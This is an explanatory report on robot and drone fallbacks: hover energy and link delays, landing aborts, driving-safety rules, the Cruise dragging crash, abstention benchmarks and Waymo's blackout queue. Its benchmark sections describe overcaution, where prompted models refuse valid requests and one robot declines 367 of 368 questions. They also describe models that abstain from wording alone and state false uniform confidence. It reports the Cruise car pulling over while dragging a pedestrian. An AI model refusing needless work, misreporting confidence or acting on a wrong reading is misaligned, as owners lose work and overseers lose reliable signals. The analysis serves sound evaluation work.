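| On the drone | 26 J | 2.77 s | 554 J | 2.73 s | 546 J |
| Split | 15 J | 3.59 s | 718 J | 2.19 s | 438 J |
| Remote server | – | 3.87 s | 774 J | 0.83 s | 166 J |

On the poor link, splitting the model saves 11 joules on computing but uses 164 more joules on hovering. When a drone has to wait in the air for an answer, the fastest option usually also uses the least battery.

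A wheeled robot can wait without using its motors, so the energy it uses for computing matters more. The on-board model that Shin and colleagues tested used about 77 joules over 1.5 seconds for each question. Asked continuously, it would draw 51 watts and empty the 26 watt-hour battery of a TurtleBot 4, a small research robot, in half an hour. Switching the computer to its 15-watt mode raised the energy used per question to 125 joules, because each question then took more than 8 seconds. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues found in *Offload or Overload* (2026) that a large on-board processor drained robots' batteries up to 160% faster.

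The drone's low-battery calculation earlier turned on whether it could still reach home. The time it can spend waiting before it loses that option is

waiting time = (energy left − landing reserve) / power − distance home / speed over the ground

A drone should check the wind before it asks a question, because a headwind reduces the time it can wait for a reply. Suppose the drone has 30 watt-hours left, keeps 5 for landing, uses 200 watts in all conditions and is 2 kilometres from home. At 10 metres per second, the flight back takes 200 seconds, so the drone can wait 250 seconds before leaving. A headwind of 5 metres per second doubles the flight time and cuts the wait to 50 seconds, enough for one average reply from GPT-5 but not two.

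Consulting a vision-language model can also be a better use of the time than hovering. *CoDrone* (2025) compares two versions of a drone system that respond differently when a scene is hard for the main navigation model. One consulted a vision-language model, and the other hovered for a set time and then carried on as before. The first flew up to 62 metres farther on average.

### What a thin or broken link takes away

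The time needed to send a picture is its size divided by the link's capacity. The images in Azimi and colleagues' tests averaged 821 kilobytes. In one stretch of a recorded mobile connection, capacity averaged 2.1 megabits per second and sometimes fell to zero. Uploading an image then took 3.2 seconds, longer than the drone needed to produce its own answer.

A drone can save bandwidth by sending only the parts of the image that need a second opinion. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) measured this approach for drones that search for missing people. A small detector of the kind that could run on board picks the 16 places in each image most likely to show a person. The drone sends close crops of them, 154 kilobytes in total, to a larger model on the ground. Sending the crops would take 0.6 seconds on the 2.1-megabit link.

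On images from 15 mountain locations that neither model had seen, the ground model raised the share of people found from 44.9% to 53.7% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 2.4 to 12.5 percentage points). About half of the gain came from one location. False detections fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per image, but this difference could be due to chance.

The ground model can assess only what the drone sends. In video that Venkat and Anjali took from 117 metres up, the detector's 16 selections included a walking person in up to 92% of images. Across their flights at several heights, the selections included a person who kept still in earth-coloured clothes in at most 7.5% of images. A better radio link would not have helped that person, because the drone can't refer something to the ground model if its detector missed it.

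Other systems send a case to a remote model only when the on-board model's confidence is low. *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (2025) analyses such a device, assuming that the remote model is always right. In practice, the remote model can fall well short of that. When Shin and colleagues graded answers to short questions from 0 to 1, the remote model averaged 0.70 and the on-board one 0.68. Sending such questions to the remote model saves time and energy but adds little accuracy. Losing the link can also stop a device from improving if, like the one Gangrade and colleagues analyse, it gets feedback only on the cases it sends.

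Even with a strong signal, a robot may wait a long time for a reply if the server is busy. In Shin and colleagues' tests, a queue at the server sometimes made it better to run the main vision-language model on the robot, but weak signal never did. The median reply took 0.83 seconds when the server was free and 10.1 seconds with ten other clients. They trained a policy that considers the queue, the signal and the robot's power mode. With the robot's computer at full power, 1.4% of the policy's answers were late, compared with 47.1% for a method that considers only signal strength. The improvement was smaller when averaged over three power modes, with 33.2% of answers late compared with 56.6%, because the on-board model was often too slow as well in the weaker modes. In simulation, a simple threshold on the queue, tuned for each task and power mode, worked about as well as the trained policy.

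Robots that handle objects tolerate even less delay. Pohland and colleagues found that a few tens of milliseconds of added delay could lower manipulation accuracy by more than 10%. Compressing the images saves bandwidth and lets the robot send them faster, but it lowered accuracy by nearly 20%.

A moving robot may also leave radio coverage before the answer arrives. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) points out that the robot needs a signal both where it asks and where it receives the reply. A drone about to fly behind a building may have to ask early, or hover at the corner and use battery power while it waits. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a robot that keeps working by combining older remote guidance with fresh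 camera images. The robot still needs a local fallback for long disconnections, because the guidance eventually goes out of date.

### Breaking off a landing

The lower a drone descends, the less room it has to abandon a landing. In *Autonomous UAV Landing on a Heaving Platform Using Gated Recurrent Unit Prediction*, Prachand, Shankar and colleagues (2026) built a drone that lands on a platform moving up and down like a ship's deck. A neural network uses the last 40 seconds of the platform's motion to predict the next 6 seconds, and the drone aims to touch down at the top of a rise, when the platform is almost still.

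On the way down, the drone keeps comparing its clearance with the distance it would need to brake:

h = d − 0.27 − (s² − 0.3²) / (2 × 0.7)

Here d is the height of the drone's centre above the deck in metres, and s is their closing speed in metres per second. The drone's centre is 0.27 metres above the deck at contact, 0.3 metres per second is the touchdown speed the controller allows for, and 0.7 is the assumed braking rate. If h falls below zero, the drone climbs back to its hovering height, waits four seconds and looks for another peak. If the drone is descending at 0.4 metres per second and the deck isn't rising or falling, it has to break off when its centre is less than 0.32 metres above the deck. If the deck is also rising at 0.4 metres per second, the closing speed is 0.8 metres per second and the limit is 0.66 metres.

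The drone landed 20 times, 14 on the first attempt and 6 on the second, and every contact was slower than 1 metre per second. It commits to landing by cutting its motors when its landing gear is 10 centimetres above the deck. Prachand and colleagues found that a lower cut-off height led to more aborted approaches and a higher one to a harder drop. Choosing the height is another compromise between over-abstention and a mistake, although here the mistake is only a rough landing.

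The drone was designed not to wait for the deck to become calm, because waiting would use energy it needs for its mission. The experiment was indoors, with vertical motion only. It had no comparison drone that couldn't abort, so it doesn't show how many of the aborted approaches would have ended badly.

In simulations by Ortiz and colleagues, a drone had to judge what was on the surface before landing. When an alarm went off over a city, a vision-language model ranked up to five possible landing places. The drone flew to the top-ranked one, and the model looked again before confirming or cancelling the descent. With GPT-5, 15 of 20 landings were safe. Two ended on cluttered roofs, two ended on highways, and one was forced after ten rounds without a confirmed landing place. In the last round, the model rejected a clear roof because it mistook pipes for birds.

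Ten rounds of two questions each take 8.6 minutes at 25.8 seconds per answer. Hovering for that long at 200 watts uses 29 watt-hours. The experiment limited the number of rounds, but a real drone also needs a limit based on its remaining energy, or it may lose power and crash before it finishes comparing roofs.

In another run, the model chose a highway while it was empty, cancelled when a car appeared, and kept returning until it landed there in the fifth round. Each decision was reasonable given the current image, but an empty road is likely to have traffic again soon. Ortiz and colleagues conclude that the drone should have searched elsewhere. *Alt-UAV* (2026) prevents such loops by having the drone ignore any place it has rejected at close range for the rest of the search. This saves time and battery but makes a mistaken rejection permanent, which would be serious if the drone rejected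 the only clear roof because it had pipes on it.

### Designing the fallback

A fallback should not depend on the resource that has run short, so designers need a different fallback for each shortage. A robot can't call a remote assistant when its radio link has failed, and a drone can't fly home if it doesn't have enough battery to get there.

The European Union's product rules for drones, Delegated Regulation 2019/945, require drones in classes C1 to C3 to have a predictable way to recover a lost radio link or end the flight with as little effect as possible on people and other aircraft. These classes include most camera drones. A typical procedure is to hover briefly in case the signal returns, climb to a preset height, fly home and land. This works only if the drone knows its position and has enough battery and a clear route at that height. Operators of PX4, a widely used open-source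 autopilot, can set one battery level at which the drone returns home and a lower one at which it lands wherever it is.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, because its wings need airflow to hold it up, so the closest it can come is to fly in circles. At 15 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 40 metres and takes 17 seconds. The aircraft needs that much clear air to wait, and its camera angle on any one spot on the ground changes constantly. It also can't stop above a landing strip to check for people, so if it needs to break off the approach, it has to do so while it still has the height and speed to climb away.

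Walking robots have the opposite problem, since they can stand still but fall when the power goes off. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for machinery, requires an emergency stop to cut the power, either immediately or after a controlled stop. A humanoid could use the controlled stop to kneel or sit down first, but this takes time, floor space and a working balance system. The International Organization for Standardization has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.

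A car's fallback state is usually called a "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Stopping in the lane or pulling over can qualify. United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. Under it, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop, then aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres per hour, it travels 360 metres during a 10-second wait and another 163 while braking at that limit, so the system must be able to drive safely for more than 500 metres after asking the driver to take over.

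A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how a sensible fallback, pulling over, can injure someone. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the order in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, the Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

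In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car therefore tried to get out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise updated the software on 950 cars. It estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary test driving to reveal reliably. In 2024 the regulator imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's first crash reports had left out the dragging.

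The car had arguably reached a minimal risk condition when it first stopped. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but the car must know what is around and beneath it, and a collision can make that knowledge unreliable. Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as staying in the lane. The car should then stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above 0.1%. After it has hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, the chance is far higher than that.

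## How well do present systems decline, and do the tests count the cost?

A fallback is useful only if the robot recognizes when it needs one. In recent tests, models that plan for robots or answer questions about a scene rarely declined when they should have. Adding a few lines to the prompt made them decline much more often, but in the tests that also included valid requests, the models began to decline many of those too.

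### Questions a robot cannot answer

After their survey of household questions, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called AbstainEQA. It contains 1,636 questions that a robot should decline and 1,636 that it can answer, all about indoor scenes. In most of the test, the model sees images from a recorded tour. In a smaller part, with 184 questions of each kind, a simulated robot explores the building before it responds. GPT-4o judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 92% of the time in a check.

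The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall of six models, at 42.8%, compared with 91.2% for people. Recall varied widely with the reason for declining.

| Why the robot should decline | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The images lack the information | Who put the vase on the table? | 52% | 86% | 99% |
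| Answering requires touching something | What is inside the box? | 25% | 61% | 99% |
| The question assumes something false | What is the teddy bear made of? (There is no bear.) | 13% | 40% | 94% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 13% | 15% | 75% |
| Several objects fit the description | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 4% | 4% | 89% |

No model declined more than 11% of the time when several objects fitted the description. In the exploring part of the test, the robot also wasted effort on these and other unanswerable questions. It processed an average of 51 images per question, compared with 36 for answerable questions, and reached the right place in 61% of runs instead of 77%. Its behaviour also became erratic. Of 100 successful runs, 44 were longer than the matching run with an answerable question and 40 were shorter.

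Some of the benchmark's labels are stricter than many users would be. When asked a ceiling's height, a model estimated 8 to 9 feet, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to decline. Recall gives this mistake the same weight as a wrong answer about a wet bathroom floor, even though a rough height is good enough for choosing a lamp and the wrong answer about the floor can put someone in hospital.

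Wu and colleagues then tried two prompts. The short one told the model that it might need to abstain, and the detailed one listed the reasons for abstaining, with rules for each. The table adds precision, the share of the model's abstentions that were right. The last column can be calculated from the other two because the test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| System | Prompt | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions declined |
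|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recorded tours | Standard | 29% | 77% | 9% |
| | Short reminder | 76% | 57% | 58% |
| | Detailed rules | 62% | 60% | 41% |
| HM-EQA, exploring robot | Standard | 27% | 57% | 21% |
| | Short reminder | 82% | 56% | 65% |
| | Detailed rules | 99.5% | 49.9% | 100% |

With the detailed rules, the exploring robot declined 367 of 368 questions. The only one it answered was a question it should have declined.

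The exploring robot with detailed rules had the highest F1 score in the table, 66.4 out of 100. F1 is a widely used average of precision and recall. On a balanced test, a robot that declines every question scores 66.7, so a researcher who chose by F1 would prefer it to every robot in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 59.6, although 92% of its abstentions were right.

### Orders a robot should not carry out

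Yeke and colleagues tested orders instead of questions. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, pairs 6,069 instructions with 1,250 images from robot datasets. The instructions fall into eight categories, ranging from missing objects to contradictory demands, such as handing over a block without touching it. The researchers used a vision-language model to list the objects in each image, fixed rules to determine which orders would be faulty, and 171 templates to word them. If the model missed an object, a valid order could be included in the test as faulty.

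Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest abstention rate, at 39.0%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed to plan for robots, abstained on 16.5%. The six main models abstained on an average of 41.3% of orders when the object was missing and 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. GPT-5.4 went ahead with all 420 of these ambiguous orders. Another model sorted GPT-5.4's 5,289 failures by cause. The most common cause, with 964 cases, was picking one plausible object without asking. In 430 cases, it invented an object that wasn't in the image.

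One template produces orders such as "pick up the red bowl" for a scene with two red bowls. The test counts every choice of a bowl as a failure, even when the bowls are interchangeable and asking which one to pick up would waste the owner's time.

Longer reasoning did not make the models more cautious. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of the orders without reasoning and on 9.8% at the highest reasoning level. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps a model build a plausible plan for an order it should have declined. In AbstainEQA, the largest Qwen3-VL model's recall also fell, from 31% to 22%, when it reasoned first.

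The standard prompt probably accounts for part of these low rates. It told each model to "respond with what you would do to complete the task" and did not mention declining. Yeke and colleagues therefore tested 1,000 of the instructions again with a list of reasons to abstain, a set of worked examples, or both added to the prompt.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
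| With a list of reasons | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| With both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The jump from 18% to 94% shows that the model could recognize most of the faults once it was allowed to mention them. But the list of reasons covered all eight categories in the test, and the worked examples included one from each, so the gain may be smaller for faults that are not on the list.

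The larger problem is that RoboAbstention contains no orders the robot should carry out. A robot that refused everything would score 100%. One worked example in the prompt shows a valid order, to pick up a blue sponge, but the experiments did not measure whether the models still obeyed such orders.

If 5% of an owner's orders are faulty, raising the abstention rate on those orders from 18.2% to 93.6% prevents about 3.8 mistakes per 100 orders. If the new prompt also makes the robot refuse an extra 4% of the 95 valid orders, it adds 3.8 needless refusals. The short reminder in AbstainEQA raised needless refusals by 49 percentage points. Even a tenth of that increase would add more needless refusals than the number of mistakes prevented.

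The scoring also ignores how a robot declines. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, applied its rules reliably, agreeing with human labels on 97.5% of 200 responses. But those rules put a flat refusal, a request for clarification and a plan to look around first in the same category, even though the three use very different amounts of a person's time and the robot's battery.

### Caution that depends on wording

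A model can score well on paired questions without looking at the scene. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of abstaining, which raised its accuracy at distinguishing answerable and unanswerable questions from 59.6% to 86.5%. They then removed the images to check whether the model was relying on them.

| Method | What it used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Question and correct images | 86.5% |
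| Fine-tuned model | Question and random images | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuned model | Question only | 86.5% |
| Simple classifier based on word counts | Question only | 85.9% |

The model had learned which words, such as "who", tend to appear in unanswerable questions. It gave the same response to "What shape is the mirror?" whether the room had one mirror or several. A robot trained this way would refuse harmless questions that contain those words and answer dangerous ones that don't.

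The layout of a prompt can matter as much as the wording of the question. Pathak and Krishna gave six open vision-language models images of a failed robot task and a list of possible causes, including "cannot be determined". Qwen2.5-VL chose that option for every failed grasp when it was listed last, but for only 3% to 6% of them when it was listed first. With the option first, the model chose whichever cause came second on 33 of 35 failed grasps. Two models refused to diagnose nearly all the failed grasps under every layout. The images revealed little about the cause of those failures, but one of the two models refused almost as often when the images did explain the failure, so its refusals may not reflect sound caution.

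Offering a model the option to abstain can also make it abstain more. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial language models on logic questions that each had a definite answer, "true" or "false". When the researchers added "unknown" as a third choice, the models picked it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Replacing "unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

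The effect was slight on questions that already had four options, and it was weaker in larger models of the one family that Ling and colleagues tested at several sizes. Moving "unknown" up or down the list changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. This differs sharply from the result for Qwen2.5-VL, perhaps because Pathak and Krishna used smaller models and asked about images. Ling and colleagues tested only text, but robot planners often use such lists. KnowNo, for example, always adds "an option not listed here".

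Ling and colleagues regard these abstentions as a bias, because the models got about 66% of the same questions right when "unknown" was no longer available. Guessing would give 50%, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, a score of 66% means that it knew about a third of the answers. By Chow's rule, a model that would be right 66% of the time should decline whenever declining is less than 0.34 times as bad as a mistake. The experiment shows that the wording changes how often a model declines. Whether the model then declines too often depends on how bad declining is compared with a mistake, which the experiment did not specify.

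### The same scores with costs attached

AbstainEQA includes answerable questions, so its results can be rescored with a loss for each kind of error. Suppose answering an unanswerable question has a loss of 1 and declining an answerable one has a loss of r. The table gives the total loss for 100 questions, of which 32.4% are unanswerable, as in the survey by Wu and colleagues. It leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it uses a run with a recall of 44.1%.

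| System | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 32.4 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Declines everything | **6.8** | 33.8 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, standard prompt | 23.7 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, short reminder | 11.7 | 27.3 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.4 | **19.4** | **20.8** |

The short reminder improves Qwen2.5-VL-7B only if r is below about 0.46. If r is below 0.28, a robot that declines every question has a lower loss than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the test.

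Few people would buy a robot that never answers, so r must usually be higher than that. It also varies with the question. An owner who asks about a lamp loses more from a refusal than from a slightly wrong answer. If she asks whether the floor is wet, r could be well below 0.1, because she can check for herself and a wrong answer might make her fall. Averaging over both questions would hide this difference, so a benchmark should assign a cost to each case.

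### Do models ask less when questions cost more?

Pathak and Krishna assigned a penalty to asking a question. They simulated a robot arm that had just failed at a task, for example because an object slipped out of its gripper. The robot could act on its own diagnosis of the failure or first ask a person one question. The researchers had created each failure deliberately, so they knew its cause.

A correct repair costs 1 and a wrong one costs 11, because the robot has to undo it and start again. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of

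p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

A question costs C. The simulated person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. Asking therefore has an expected cost of

C + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = C + 3 − 1.5p

The two costs are equal when p = (8 − C)/8.5. Below that accuracy, the robot should ask.

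| Price of a question | Ask if the diagnosis is right less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

If a robot chooses the right repair 40% of the time, acting has an expected cost of 7.0. Asking has an expected cost of 5.4 if the question costs 3, so the robot should ask. If the question costs 6, the expected cost of asking rises to 8.4, so the robot should act, even though it will probably choose the wrong repair.

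The six models, which had between 7 and 16 billion parameters, diagnosed failed grasps correctly about a third of the time when they had to name a cause. At that accuracy, asking is worthwhile up to a price of about 5.3, so the models should have asked every time at prices of 1 and 3, and never at 6 and 10. Pathak and Krishna used this as a reference policy and measured each model's regret, meaning how far its average cost exceeded the reference policy's. The table covers failed grasps, with the costs stated in the prompt. The regrets have margins of error between 1.1 and 1.8.

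| Model | Asked at price 3 | Asked at price 10 | Regret at price 3 | Regret at price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 100% | 100% | −0.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 100% | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 100% | 100% | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 86% | 86% | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 86% | 77% | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 23% | 29% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

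None of the models adjusted properly to the penalty for asking a question. Three of them asked every time. Llama asked slightly more often when the penalty was 10 than when it was 3. Its regret was low at 10 only because it seldom asked at any penalty, and when the penalty was 1, its regret reached 5.05.

In one version of the prompt, Pathak and Krishna told the models to ask whenever their chance of being right was below the calculated threshold, but this did not solve the problem. Qwen2.5-VL still asked every time. Cosmos-Reason2 asked about only 11% of failed grasps, because it rated its confidence at 100 in every case, so its stated confidence never fell below the threshold. The rule needs a reliable estimate of p, which a designer can get by testing the robot on staged failures before putting it to work.

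A test that measured only success would have missed all of this and favored asking every time, whatever the drawbacks. The four models with enough data succeeded 70% to 81% of the time when they asked, far more often than when they relied on their own diagnosis.

A robot can also get information from its own sensors instead of asking a person. The cause of a slipped grasp hardly shows in camera images, but the robot's force sensors record it. A classifier trained on the force data identified the cause 98.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the best one trained on images. When Pathak and Krishna gave Qwen2.5-VL ten lines of text summarizing the force data along with the images, its accuracy rose from 31% to 51%. If reading the sensors costs 0.5, the expected cost of that option is about 6.4. When a question costs 6, this is lower than the expected cost of acting immediately (7.9) or asking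 (8.5), so the robot should read its sensors. When a question costs 3, asking is still best, at 5.5.

The value of a question also depends on how people answer. The simulated person normally named the cause in nearly the same words as the robot's list. When the replies described the cause indirectly, for example by saying the object "kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen2.5-VL's success rate after asking fell from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%. The other two models' success rates changed little. A robot that misunderstands ordinary speech should ask less often than the formula suggests, unless the designer measures q, the chance of a useful answer, with real people.

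These results come from small models, a simulator and 35 or 36 test episodes per type of failure. Larger models may respond better to costs. The method would work for them too, because it needs only their accuracy and a list of costs.

### Building a test that counts the cost

A sound test pairs valid requests with faulty ones so that the robot has to look at the scene to tell them apart. AbstainEQA often changes the question, which lets a model learn from the wording alone when to abstain. Wu and colleagues suggest using the same question in different scenes. "Bring me the mug" could be clear in a kitchen with one mug, ambiguous in one with three different mugs, and impossible in one with none. A robot that ignores its camera cannot get all three right, because the words are identical.

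Valid orders would be easy to add to RoboAbstention, since its first step already lists the visible objects in each image. If a robot carried out 75 valid orders without refusing any, we could be 95% confident that it needlessly refuses fewer than 4% of such orders. Researchers should also report scores for a robot that always acts, one that always declines and one that is given only the text. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a score of 66 or 86 reflects any judgement.

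Test results should give the two error rates separately, so that owners can work out the expected loss in their own homes, whether 5% or 30% of their orders are faulty. A single accuracy figure applies only to the mix of orders in the test. On AbstainEQA, where half the questions are unanswerable, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly between answering and declining 60% of the time without the short reminder and 59% with it. At the survey's proportion of unanswerable questions, the same error rates give 71% without the reminder and 53% with it.

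Both error rates depend on how cautious the designer makes the robot, so one pair of rates describes only one setting. A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage, as the table of ten household objects did for three thresholds. If two robots' curves cross, one robot is better for a cautious owner and the other for an owner who wants more done.

Such a curve requires a confidence score that varies. Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 for every failed grasp in the act-or-ask test when it had the option of refusing, so any threshold would make it act on all of them or none. Pathak and Krishna also measured how much each model could save by asking only when its confidence was low, as a share of what an ideal robot would save by asking exactly when it is wrong. Three models achieved none of the possible saving and Cosmos-Reason2 achieved 8%. Pixtral achieved 56%, but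 only when its confidence was taken from the probabilities it assigned to its tokens, because its stated confidence didn't help.

Testing at several prices reveals faults that a single price can hide. At a price of 3, Cosmos3-Nano's regret was indistinguishable from zero because it asked every time, which happens to be right at that price. At a price of 10, its average cost was 13.0, two-thirds more than the reference policy's 7.8. A test should include at least one price on each side of the point where the best action changes.

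Regret is easier to interpret than raw cost, because some cases have a high cost however well the robot decides. But regret depends on the choice of reference. The reference in the act-or-ask study uses only the model's average accuracy for each type of failure, which the researchers estimated from 25 episodes. A model that could distinguish its good diagnoses from its bad ones would beat this reference, giving it a negative regret. A model could also beat it by luck, and all the negative regrets in the study were small enough to be due to luck. Reporting the ideal robot's cost alongside the reference's shows how much improvement is still possible.

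None of these tests has a real deadline. AbstainEQA limits the number of steps an exploring robot can take, but doesn't penalize it for using them. In the act-or-ask study, the answer always arrives in time. Suppose instead that it arrives in time with probability t, and that the robot otherwise falls back on its own diagnosis. Asking is then worthwhile only if

C < t × (8 − 8.5p)

If half the answers come too late, a question that costs 3 is worth asking only when a question that costs 6 and is always answered in time would be. The robot should then ask only when its accuracy is below 24%, rather than below 59%. This still assumes that waiting itself does no harm, which is not true for a hovering drone.

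A test for drones should vary the battery level, the delay before a reply and the distance home, and record how much energy the drone has left when it decides. If two drones decline the same landing but one lacks the power to fly home, a score based only on whether they declined would rate them equally.

### Newer robot models

AbstainEQA, RoboAbstention and the act-or-ask study do not include two newer Google models, so the low scores in those tests may not apply to current robots. Google released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents it as a step towards whole-body control, fine dexterity and teamwork. In November Google announced a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety.

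Google has also started to test declining directly. Its *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a benchmark for models that supervise a robot's movements. The benchmark tests whether the models enforce safety limits, monitor the surroundings, judge whether a task is physically possible and ask people for clarification. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it is called ASIMOV-Agentic and also tests whether the models refuse unsafe commands. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card refers readers to a separate technical report for the results on resolving uncertainty.

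ASIMOV-Agentic is closer to testing a working robot than a set of still images is, because the model has to watch a task in progress and choose among several ways to decline. How often the robot asks for help on tasks it could have done alone would be as informative as how often it asks on tasks it could not. Without a measure of these unnecessary requests, ASIMOV-Agentic scores would have the same weakness as RoboAbstention's.

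Google also reports that ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. The usefulness of this depends partly on how often the humanoid stops. If people walk past 20 times an hour and each stop lasts 30 seconds, it loses a sixth of its working time. It loses more if the model mistakes a coat on a chair for a person. A test that counts only collisions would not measure any of this lost time.

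## What happens when a whole fleet hesitates at once?

In the tests described so far, one robot faced one problem, and someone was free to answer its questions. A company that runs hundreds of robots has a limited number of people to answer their questions. If many robots become unsure at the same time, the answers come late. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

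### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the fire. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that they could go. These requests piled up, replies came late, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

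Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. A car that asks for confirmation waits until someone answers. Some signals were dark by noon, but confirmation requests did not rise far above normal until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some later reports counted the stops as 1,500 or 1,600 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

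City records show problems before and after the hour Waymo describes. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews in. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension did not clear the cars already on the street.

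Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A simple calculation shows how a fleet can jam even if each car follows a sensible rule.

### How the queue forms

In an invented example, a power cut makes each of 800 cars ask remote staff for confirmation after every 5 minutes of driving. The staff can answer 20 requests a minute, so they need 800/20 = 40 minutes to answer every car once. In each 40-minute cycle, a car drives for 5 minutes and waits for 35, so at any moment about 100 cars are moving and 700 are standing still.

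On a normal day, each car makes one request per 200 minutes of driving. The fleet makes 4 requests a minute, a fifth of what the staff can handle, so answers come almost immediately. The table shows the cases between these two.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute if no car had to wait | Wait for an answer | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 4 | Almost none | Almost none |
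| 50 minutes | 16 | Short | Few |
| 20 minutes | 40 | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 30 minutes | 600 |
| 5 minutes | 160 | 35 minutes | 700 |

Requests can rise to four times the normal rate with little delay, but at ten times the normal rate half the fleet is stopped. This may be why Waymo's cars handled dark signals for several hours before the backlog formed. The queue also grows quickly. If the cars in the example send requests at random times, about 600 are waiting within ten minutes of the lights going out.

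The real staffing figures are not public. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

The size of the fleet matters as much as the rule. If 100 cars each sent a request every 5 minutes, the staff would get 20 a minute and would just keep up. This fits Waymo's explanation that it set up its confirmation rule early in its deployment, found that it worked in smaller outages, and is now revising it "to match our current scale".

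### Why testing one car at a time misses this

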